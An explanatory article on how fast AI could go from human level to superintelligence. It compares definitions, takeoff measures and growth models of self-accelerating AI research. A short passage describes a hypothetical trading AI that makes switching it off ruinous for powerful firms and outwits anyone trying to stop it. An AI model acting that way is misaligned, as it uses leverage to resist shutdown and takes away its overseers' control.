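# Takeoff speed and the risk from narrow versus general superhuman AI

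## What superintelligence and takeoff mean

Superintelligence is hypothetical intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field of thought. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) call the period between the first AI systems that roughly match people and the first that are superintelligent "takeoff". They disagree about how long it would last. They also disagree about whether an AI system must be superintelligent to cause a catastrophe, or whether great skill in one or two dangerous fields would be enough.

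### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

The idea in its modern form comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good supported building such a machine, and opened the paper with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early.

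Good's argument depends less on the word "all" than it seems to. He needed the word so that his definition would include machine design. A machine that surpassed every engineer at designing machines but was hopeless at law and poetry could start the same intelligence explosion, unless designing machines draws on nearly every other mental ability.

Later discussion mostly starts from *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's (2014) book-length treatment of Good's scenario. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, quote his tentative definition of a superintelligence as an intellect of any kind whose ability "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all the domains people care about. Bostrom defined it by performance and left open how such an intellect would work and whether it would be conscious.

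Bostrom also used another wording, which Yorick Wilks (2019) quoted in a lecture critical of him. It makes the comparison with "the best current human minds" and requires breadth across "many very general cognitive domains". This version is stricter in using the best minds as the standard, rather than just humans, but it requires superiority in only many domains, rather than virtually all. Bostrom conceded that the definition was vague. Wilks explained that it has to mention breadth because computers have long outperformed people in narrow fields from arithmetic to chess, and would otherwise already count as superintelligent.

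### Faster minds, more minds, better minds

Bostrom described three forms that a superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group's guide to his book, illustrates them with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A competent programmer's mind running on a computer at a thousand times the normal speed would finish a year's work of 2,000 hours in two hours, and the outside world would seem almost motionless to it.

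A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds working together. It does best on jobs that split into parts. A hundred thousand copies of that same programmer, at ordinary speed, could each search a different part of a bank's software for security holes. The copies help much less when a job does not split. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who runs at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one person would.

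A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, even if it is no faster than they are at other work. Bostrom compares this gap to the one between humans and other animals. No number of chimpanzees, given any length of time, would prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. A quality superintelligence might find proofs that are as far beyond human mathematicians as that one is beyond chimpanzees.

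Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, since a fast enough mind, or a large enough crowd of minds, could do the research needed to build a better mind. So the three forms differ only in what they can do directly. Getting from one form to another could take a long time, though, so anyone forecasting when superintelligence will arrive has to specify which form they mean.

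### Chess engines, Go programs and the demand for generality

Besides these three forms, Bostrom allowed for what he called domain-specific superintelligence, a system that vastly surpasses people in one field and is useless outside it. Erler and Müller's examples are Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, a Google program that plays Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi at a superhuman level. They add that Deep Blue is the narrower of the two, which shows that narrowness comes in degrees. Below, "narrow superhuman system" means one that exceeds the best humans in one or a few domains but not in most others, and "general superintelligence" means one that meets Bostrom's main definition.

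It was not obvious beforehand that narrow systems could be this strong. A special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor turned out to be enough to play chess like a grandmaster. Bostrom recounts that people had once supposed, perhaps reasonably, that this would take a good deal of general intelligence, including abstract concepts, flexible plans and maybe a model of the opponent's thinking. He thought natural language might be different, because a machine that understood it as well as an adult might already be able to do everything else people can do, or come very close. Nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance whether a given skill is more like chess or more like language as he pictured it.

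*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Google DeepMind, gives a more recent and more demanding definition. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. It explicitly excludes AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, from ASI because each is superhuman in a single domain.

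They also require the machine to outperform large groups of human experts, and they suggest a test. In it, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation, work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI should reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The test limits the experts to 2010 technology because they could otherwise "solve" any problem by building an ASI and asking it. This is much harder than outperforming one clever person, so a system could satisfy Good's definition and still fail the test.

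Genewein and colleagues use a theoretical measure of intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. On this measure intelligence is a continuum, and they neither claim a sharp line between AGI and ASI nor see a need to fix exactly where superintelligence begins. Because the score is an average, it does not show how a system's ability varies between tasks. They note that an actual system may be far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, and that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things.

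Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, that because AI abilities will arrive unevenly, there is no clear point at which somebody has "achieved AGI". They say governments should instead track particular dangerous capabilities, and single out cyber attack, virology and fully autonomous AI research. They point out that a system could be a security concern even if it cannot fold clothes or drive a car.

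They nonetheless keep the word superintelligence, for AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and regard it as a clearer goalpost than AGI. But their objection to AGI may apply here too. If abilities arrive at different times, there is no clear point at which a system has reached "nearly all", and somebody still has to decide which missing skills are too minor to count. The better defence of the term may be that such a system would be easy to recognise, even if nobody could say exactly when it qualified.

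### Takeoff and its three speeds

Takeoff is the period between the creation of a machine with human-level general intelligence and the arrival of a radically superintelligent one. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, describes Bostrom's three categories of takeoff by length. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

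Bostrom's bands reflect how much people could do during a takeoff. Within days, they could do little beyond carrying out plans they had already made. Within a few years, a government could pass an emergency law, and over several decades, societies could try out institutions and replace the ones that failed. Usage has changed since 2014, so "fast" and "slow" now mean little unless a writer also gives a length of time. Many writers call a takeoff of a few years slow, where Bostrom would have called it moderate, and others call it fast because institutions could not adapt in time.

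Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, but did not rule out a slow one. He modeled the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows as the effort going into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. He expected the effort to grow as AI reached human level, partly because success would attract money and people. The system would then reach a point he called the crossover, after which it would do most of the work of improving itself, and would get better at that work as it became smarter. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and it is what Good described as an intelligence explosion.

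How soon a system would reach the crossover is much less clear, and *Superintelligence 6* treats this as the most doubtful part of the case. It uses a hypothetical example in which Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. If Google's own staff spend about 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, they save only 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast as the last one. This feedback loop is far too weak to produce explosive growth. A tool has to do a large share of the work of improving itself before the loop speeds up progress much.

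### Fast progress and sudden progress

The speed of a takeoff is different from its suddenness, though people often confuse the two. A discontinuity is a jump in capability far above the earlier trend. Progress can be very fast without a discontinuity, and a large one can occur in the middle of a slow takeoff.

Suppose a typical person scores 100 on a single scale of ability, superintelligence begins at 1,600, and the best AI system's score has been doubling every month for years. The score reaches 100, then 200, 400, 800 and 1,600, so the takeoff lasts four months. Every one of those scores lies exactly on the existing trend, so anyone could have predicted the date of superintelligence by extending it.

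In another imaginary world, the best score rises by 10 points a year until it reaches 100. The following year, a new method lifts it to 300, a large discontinuity equal to twenty years of ordinary progress. Progress then returns to its old rate, so the remaining 1,300 points take another 130 years, and the takeoff is slow even by Bostrom's generous measure.

Fast progress and discontinuous progress differ in how much warning they give. Fast but steady progress leaves little time to act, but people watching it can see what is coming and prepare. With a sudden jump, the first sign of a dangerous ability may be the ability itself. Evidence that AI is improving quickly is therefore not evidence that it will improve in jumps, and the absence of past jumps does not show that there will be plenty of time.

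### Two linked questions

In both imaginary worlds, AI ability falls on a single scale. Real AI systems have many abilities that improve at different rates, which raises two questions.

The first question is how much people's predictions of a fast or slow takeoff depend on what they mean by superintelligence. The second is whether people should fear catastrophe mainly from narrow superhuman systems, which surpass them in a few hazardous fields, or from a general superintelligence, which surpasses them at nearly everything.

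A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6* suggested that a takeoff might not involve anything people would call general intelligence, if an AI could optimise extremely well in one area critical to civilisation, such as warfare or finance. One example would be a stock-trading system that arranged its investments so that switching it off would ruin a wide range of powerful firms. The reader added that the system would also need to outwit anyone who tried to stop it, and it is hard to say how much general ability that would require.

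Suppose AI passes the best human experts at AI research in a certain year, at cyber attack two years later, and at running a building site or a delicate negotiation fifteen years after that. By Bostrom's main definition, superintelligence arrives only near the end of this sequence, and the takeoff looks slow. For someone defending a power grid, the important event would come fifteen years earlier, when AI passed the experts at cyber attack. The dates would also be linked. Good's argument requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, so a system that far ahead in AI research alone might bring all the later dates forward, while still failing at tasks most people find easy.

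## How the definition of superintelligence changes the length of a takeoff

To measure a takeoff, a forecaster has to choose which events mark its start and end. Bostrom measured from human-level AI to superintelligence. AI Impacts, a research group, describes takeoff more loosely, as AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, and notes that the criteria for saying it has happened are generally ambiguous.

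Even the start of a takeoff is hard to date. *AGI is not a milestone*, a sceptical essay, argues that no level of capability has special significance, so nobody could observe the moment when AGI arrives. Some prominent commentators have already called o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, a kind of AGI. If they are right, the takeoff began when o3 came out and is already too long to be fast by Bostrom's standard. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean something milder by it than others do. They therefore date the start of the takeoff too early and exaggerate how long it will last.

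In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could readily do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it could do all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gave about a 50 per cent chance that this would take less than three years. With the same beliefs about the future, the chance fell to about 30 per cent when he counted only the tasks in AI research and development. The estimates differ because he expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do 20 per cent of the economy's tasks, it would be doing more than 20 per cent of AI research and progress would already have sped up, so the economy-wide measure leaves out some of the slow early part.

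Bostrom used calendar time as a guide to how much people could do during a takeoff. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* points out that this includes solving the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the rival meanings, reports that some critics would rather measure a takeoff by how much alignment work it allows. That is closer to what Bostrom cared about, but much harder to measure than calendar time.

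### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed measuring takeoff speed by world output, which requires no judgement about how intelligent a machine is. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. The four years must end before the one year begins because a four-year period that included the one-year doubling would also contain a doubling, so even a fast takeoff would pass the test. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of about 19 per cent, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has had.

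The test doesn't cover the possibility that world output never doubles in a single year, even if somebody builds a superintelligent computer. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* labels this possibility "no takeoff".

Output can also lag far behind technology. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI is a small part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest. Its growth hardly affects total output until AI produces nearly as much as everyone else, and then the total grows very quickly. By Christiano's test, this takeoff would be fast even though AI had improved slowly.

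A reader commenting on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* worked out when this would happen. Suppose AI can replace human work perfectly, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is also 1, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was only 1/81, so the total grew from about 1.01 to 2 over the four years before the one-year doubling. A little ordinary growth in human output makes that a full doubling, so the takeoff is slow.

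If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is 0.5 and the total is 1.5. The total has grown by only about half over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast. On these assumptions, the takeoff is fast if AI output grows by more than a factor of about three each year, and slow if it grows by less. That growth rate depends on laws, factories and customers as well as on how intelligent the AI is.

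Tobias Baumann suggested tracking the share of the world's economic activity that autonomous AI systems carry out. He wanted to avoid thresholds like "human-level", since AI will probably surpass people in some domains and not in others. He also suggested measuring a takeoff's length in economic time, which adjusts for the rate of growth. At 3 per cent growth, output takes about 23 years to double, so a year in which it doubled would count as about 23 ordinary years, and a takeoff that lasted one calendar year could count as slow.

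### One project or many

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in a series of blog posts in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records that they debated it again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. They disagreed mainly about locality, or whether one project would get far ahead of everybody else or many would advance more or less together.

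Yudkowsky thought a single system could improve too quickly for the rest of the world to control it. *Tracing the steps* quotes his image of "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson thought many people would invent and improve many technologies, each helping with the next, with no single moment when the change happens.

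Hanson argued that software copies of human brains could make world output double within months, so it is misleading to call his view a slow takeoff, as people often do. But he rejected the idea that one project, or a few, would outstrip everyone else.

Locality and speed affect each other. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the arguments about AI risk, treats a sudden jump in capability as a strong reason to expect a single leader, because one project would presumably make the jump first. High fixed costs could also keep the number of leading projects small. But even explosive progress might advance every project at about the same rate, especially if projects could easily trade code improvements. Conversely, one country could pull steadily ahead during a slow takeoff lasting thirty years.

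### Measuring by feats

Cotra calls both "AGI" and "superintelligence" slippery, and prefers to measure AI's effect on physical technology. She takes the average rate at which scientists and engineers have improved technologies such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft over the last 20 years. She then supposes that from 2028 AI can do all of their intellectual work, and asks how many years of progress at the old rate would happen in each calendar year after that.

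On the fast view, AI systems doing AI research produce a vastly superhuman system within months, while physical technology hardly changes. That system then takes months, weeks or even days to make advances that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI systems also have to take over the physical work of producing AI before each improvement greatly speeds up the next. The change takes years, and people outside the AI companies see physical signs of it earlier. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the risk expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will make research modestly faster or just keep it from slowing down.

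It is easier to agree on whether somebody has built a working molecular factory than on whether a machine is superintelligent, but the measured length of a takeoff still depends on which feat the forecaster picks. A new kind of spacecraft requires factories and test flights that a mathematical proof doesn't, so a takeoff defined as ending with the proof will probably be years shorter. A narrow superhuman system could also end the takeoff under this definition by producing the proof.

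### A fixed standard and a moving one

Bostrom also described a stronger kind of superintelligence, one vastly greater than "contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal" (quoted in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*). The objection is that "contemporary" could mean either the people of 2014, when Bostrom's book came out, or the people alive when the machine is switched on, who will have AI systems of their own.

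Suppose the best experts score 100 without AI, and the best AI system also scores 100 today but doubles its score every year. Suppose also that a system counts as superintelligent once it scores ten times as much as people do. If "people" means experts without AI, the best system becomes superintelligent during the fourth year, when its score passes 1,000. The same systems never become superintelligent if "people" includes anyone using the previous year's best system, because people with that help always score at least half as much as the newest one.

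If superintelligence means far surpassing humanity and its machines, the standard rises as the machines improve. Meeting it then depends on locality, or how far one project gets ahead of the others. If many projects keep pace with each other, none of them can meet the standard, however capable they all become. Genewein and colleagues proposed a test with a fixed standard, because it limits the human experts to the technology of 2010.

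Which standard is better depends on the question. A fixed standard is enough for judging whether a machine could design a new virus, because that depends on how hard the problem is. Whether one company or government could overpower the rest depends on the tools the others have, so the better standard compares it with its rivals at the time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that checks on power work only while no actor can vastly "out-think and out-execute" the others.

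### How soon each form could follow human-level AI

Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence would probably arrive at different times.

Human-level AI could already work faster than a person. Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Chan and colleagues treat half a million tokens as roughly one researcher's working day. At an illustrative 100 tokens a second, a system would produce that many in about 83 minutes, nearly six times as fast as a person working eight hours. Whether that is fast enough to count as a speed superintelligence is a matter of taste. If the threshold were a thousand times human speed and AI speed doubled every year, reaching it would take more than seven years.

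A collective superintelligence could come almost immediately. Chan and colleagues estimated how many researchers' worth of work an AI company could get from its existing computers once it had a system as good as an expert at AI research. They put the number of tokens that OpenAI alone could generate at about 10¹³, or ten trillion, a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. So the calculation is

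10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers,

or about 20 million. They allowed the tokens needed for a day's work to be ten times higher or lower, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers now.

Going from the first expert-level system to this workforce would require no new inventions, because the computers already exist. Genewein and colleagues compare their machine with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Twenty thousand people working 250 days a year for ten years do 50 million days of work. Twenty million AI researchers would do that much work in two and a half days, and 2 million, the bottom of the range, would take 25 days. By this count, the collective form might arrive in the same month as human-level AI.

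The estimate assumes that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems, but the first one might cost more. If it needed a hundred times as many tokens for a day's work, the 20 million would shrink to 200,000, which is outside the range but not obviously unrealistic. The half-million figure comes from models that still could not do everything a researcher does, and a better researcher might have to think for longer. The company would also have to take its computers away from paying customers.

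The bigger problem is that research does not divide neatly among 20 million workers. Many would duplicate each other's efforts, some problems have to be solved in order, and experiments also need computing power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and add that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. They also say that training a leading model can take three months or more, and a larger staff would not speed up a run that has already started.

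Copying a system does not make it cleverer, so to build a quality superintelligence developers would have to find better methods, train a new model, or both. If it took four new models, trained one after another for three months each, the takeoff would last at least a year even if the research between them took no time. Developers might avoid some of this training time by improving a single model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding methods that need less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach could go. How much a huge automated workforce would shorten the takeoff depends on how strongly progress speeds up further progress.

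Quality superintelligence in a single field could arrive before human-level AI. Chan and colleagues think AI might become superhuman at mathematics or cyber attack long before it is superhuman generally. If superhuman ability in one field were enough to mark the end of a takeoff, that end could come before human-level AI marks the start, as it did in chess.

### One invented history, four lengths

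The following history is invented, and none of its dates is a forecast.

Suppose that on 1 March 2031, a company finishes training the first system that matches human professionals at nearly all mental work, including AI research. By 6 March it is running ten million copies, which together do more research than any human institution could. On 1 March 2034, one of the system's successors starts producing mathematics and engineering designs that people could not have found in any amount of time. Diplomacy and psychotherapy take much longer, because it can be years before anyone knows whether a decision was a good one. AI does not far surpass the best unaided people at those until 1 March 2055, and by then it has far surpassed them at virtually everything else.

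Meanwhile, governments ban AI-run factories until the start of 2045. World output grows by 3 per cent a year until then, followed by 20 per cent in 2045, 40 per cent in 2046 and 100 per cent in 2047.

| What the forecaster measures | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI to collective superintelligence | 1 March 2031 | 6 March 2031 | 5 days | Fast (Bostrom) |
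| Human-level AI to quality superintelligence in science | 1 March 2031 | 1 March 2034 | 3 years | Moderate (Bostrom) |
| Human-level AI to general superintelligence, against unaided people | 1 March 2031 | 1 March 2055 | 24 years | Slow (Bostrom) |
| Unusual growth to the start of the first one-year doubling | 1 January 2045 | 1 January 2047 | 2 years | Fast (Christiano) |

Christiano's test only classifies a takeoff as fast or slow, so the two years in the last row separately measure how much warning the economy would provide. In the four years before 2047, output grows by a factor of 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.20 × 1.40, or about 1.78. That is less than a doubling, so the takeoff is fast. If governments had lifted the ban two years earlier, and output had also grown by 20 per cent in 2043 and 2044, the factor would have been about 2.42 and the takeoff slow, even though the AI systems could have been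 identical.

If the standard moves, the 24 years could become much longer, or the period might never end. The table would also look the same if a rival company had been a week behind at every step, although a rival that close would matter a great deal to Hanson and Yudkowsky.

### Disagreements about words and disagreements about the world

Two people could accept every date in that history and still argue about whether the takeoff was fast, only because they use the word differently. Some real arguments are much like this. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* complains that people use "slow" to mean smooth. A smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sudden one, since AI would be helping to build better AI throughout instead of only near the end. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes the same complaint, and compares progress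 in AI to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but not something you would want to ski down. Davidson's forecast there is clear without either "slow" or "fast". He expects it to take about three years to get from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

Other disagreements would remain however the terms were defined. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* compares an interpretation of several people's views on separate questions. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but they disagree about what the world would look like shortly before superintelligence. Yudkowsky expects a jump in capability around human level, with no significant doublings of world output on the way. Christiano expects no such jump, and he expects world output to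 go through complete doublings that take about a year each. Hanson agrees with Christiano that many comparable systems would exist side by side, but he does not expect an intelligence explosion, even though he thinks output could double every few weeks or months. The sceptic in the comparison expects each doubling to take years or longer.

Cotra thinks that much of the remaining argument over AI risk is an unacknowledged disagreement about takeoff. Some people expect AGI to keep economic growth at 2 per cent for a while longer, or to add half a percentage point. Others expect something closer to meeting an unfathomably advanced alien species within a few years. Both groups may say that AGI is close, so they sound as if they agree. A better definition would make their disagreement easier to see, but it would not settle whether AI systems that do AI research can keep speeding up their own improvement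 as the research gets harder.

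## Growth models of AI research that speeds itself up

Most current claims that AI research could speed itself up rest on an equation from the economics of innovation. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to study how growth can continue when new ideas keep getting harder to find. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. E is effective research labour, the combined work of human and automated researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers. Doubling research labour doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

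Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same size, the growth rate halves every time the software becomes twice as good. In agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, firms and governments have kept up the pace of progress only by employing many more researchers.

Full automation changes the picture because the software then supplies the researchers. If A measures how efficiently AI systems of a given ability run, doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many of them. E is then proportional to A, so E = kA for some constant k, and the growth rate becomes

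k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate of A rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller, even though AI does all the research. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r, so progress accelerates only when r is above 1.

AI systems could take over every research job without causing an intelligence explosion, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, because progress could still slow, with each doubling taking longer than the last. I. J. Good had thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

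A need not be intelligence, so these models are less vulnerable to another objection to Good, which is that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities and no single quantity can represent it in an equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes models in which A is efficiency as models of a "labour explosion", where the number of researchers keeps growing but they become no cleverer. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence. Chan and colleagues allow for more capable systems by assuming that capability gains also raise the effective number of researchers proportionally, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

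### The 17-month calculation

Chan and colleagues take their values for λ and β from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated them in 2025 from the history of three subfields of AI research. The central estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. When A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or about 2.64, while the increased difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^1.01, or about 2.01. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

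For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software alone takes to double the efficiency of training. The next eight doublings take about 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months. The total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then A has grown 512-fold and progress is a little more than ten times as fast as at the start. A year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

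The total time is proportional to the length of the first doubling. Cunningham and colleagues use an older estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, or doubles about every 7.6 months. If the first doubling takes that long, all nine would take about 29 months. But both figures describe progress made by today's mostly human workforce. If a company suddenly added millions of automated researchers, the first doubling might be much shorter.

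The value of r matters more. The table below varies r by changing λ, and keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Growth rate afterwards, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 53% as long | 10 months | 290 times |
| 1.39 (Chan and colleagues) | 76% as long | 17 months | 11 times |
| 1.2 | 87% as long | 25 months | 3.5 times |
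| 1.0 | the same | 3.4 years | unchanged |
| 0.73 | 121% as long | 8 years | about one fifth |

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9, but their 90 per cent intervals are much wider: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which progress does not accelerate. At 0.73, the bottom of one interval, the ninth doubling takes about 20 months.

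Even a precise value of r would not determine the timing. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress speeds up, but how sharply it does so depends on the difference between them. The eight-year figure in the last row is calculated with β fixed at 1.01. If λ stayed at 1.40 instead, β would have to be about 1.92 to give the same r, and nine doublings would take more than 20 years.

### How far to trust the estimates of r

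A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6, although one would expect them to get in each other's way. Ord takes λ to be at most 1 for that reason. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and the acceleration would disappear. This probably understates r, because re-estimating the equation with λ capped at 1 would likely lower β as well. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, β would be about 0.72, and progress would become ten times faster after about 23 months rather than 17.

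The data have other problems. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the authors who published in each subfield, which can leave out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. Computing power was growing rapidly in the same years, so some of the gains they attributed to software may have depended on bigger computers. If so, their r is too high for a period when hardware hardly grows. Chan and colleagues argue that r could instead be higher than existing estimates, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and a simple count of researchers may undervalue gains in their ability. Economists have tested the equation only against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates it is now used to describe.

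In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen, partly because ideas become harder to find. The AI researcher François Chollet made a related argument in a 2017 essay. He wrote that science already improves itself, because discoveries become tools for further discoveries, yet its progress has been roughly linear while the effort going into it has grown exponentially.

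The equation gives part of the answer. A scientific discovery doesn't create new scientists in proportion to its value, so in human science E does not automatically rise with A. Automated research would remove that limit. But the workforce would still have to grow fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and Ho and Whitfill's intervals don't settle whether it would.

Thorstad also argues that performance tends to grow much more slowly than the resources used to achieve it. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in ratings. Ord points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, based on a player's odds of winning. The same programs have therefore improved linearly in ratings and exponentially in odds, and it is unclear which description is better. Chollet would instead measure how efficiently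 a system learns new skills, so a system could score higher on many tests without becoming more intelligent in his sense. The growth equation depends on how much more research the better system gets done, which neither chess ratings nor odds measure.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Researchers need computers to run their experiments. Chan and colleagues leave computing power out of the equation for simplicity, but it matters a great deal in a software-driven intelligence explosion, where the workforce multiplies while the hardware stays roughly fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace E with a measure of research effort that combines labour with computing power for research. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

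Suppose that σ is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight. If K is computing power and L is labour, research effort is then

1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L).

When K and L are both 1, effort is 1. If K stays at 1 and labour (L) rises to a million, effort rises to just under 2, and no further increase in L could take it past 2.

If σ is above 1, labour can make up for fixed hardware, and growth explodes if λ exceeds β, as before. If σ is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight. With Chan and colleagues' values and a weight of one half, λ shrinks from 1.40 to 0.70, below the β of 1.01, so growth does not explode. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

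They estimated σ from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If companies responded by buying much more computing per employee, that suggests computing and researchers are good substitutes. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, well above 1.

In this calculation, a unit of computing is equally useful whatever the size of the leading models. But researchers may need experiments close to the size of those models, which have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, using the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford as the input. The cost of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, yet companies have kept paying for them, which suggests that labour is a poor substitute for experiments. This gave σ = −0.10. A negative value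 is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

So whether the data support an explosion depends on what an experiment requires. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. The two figures may rest on different definitions of training, but the gap is large. A constant ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.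 Their first estimate fell to 0.89, below the dividing line, when they calculated computing prices differently.

Companies can learn a lot from small experiments. If results from a model one thousandth the size of the leading one carry over reliably, a company can run a thousand times as many experiments. But in Whitfill and Wu's growth model, a fixed advantage like this does not change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To change them, AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, and nobody knows how far that can go.

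Fixed hardware could also limit how much new algorithms help once they are found. Some improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. Chan and colleagues give the transformer, the design behind modern language models, as an example. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which an algorithm's quality counts only up to the amount of computing power available for training. If that amount is 100, raising quality from 50 to 100 doubles the system's capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Automated researchers might then discover excellent algorithms that nobody has enough computing power to use.

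### Tasks that resist automation

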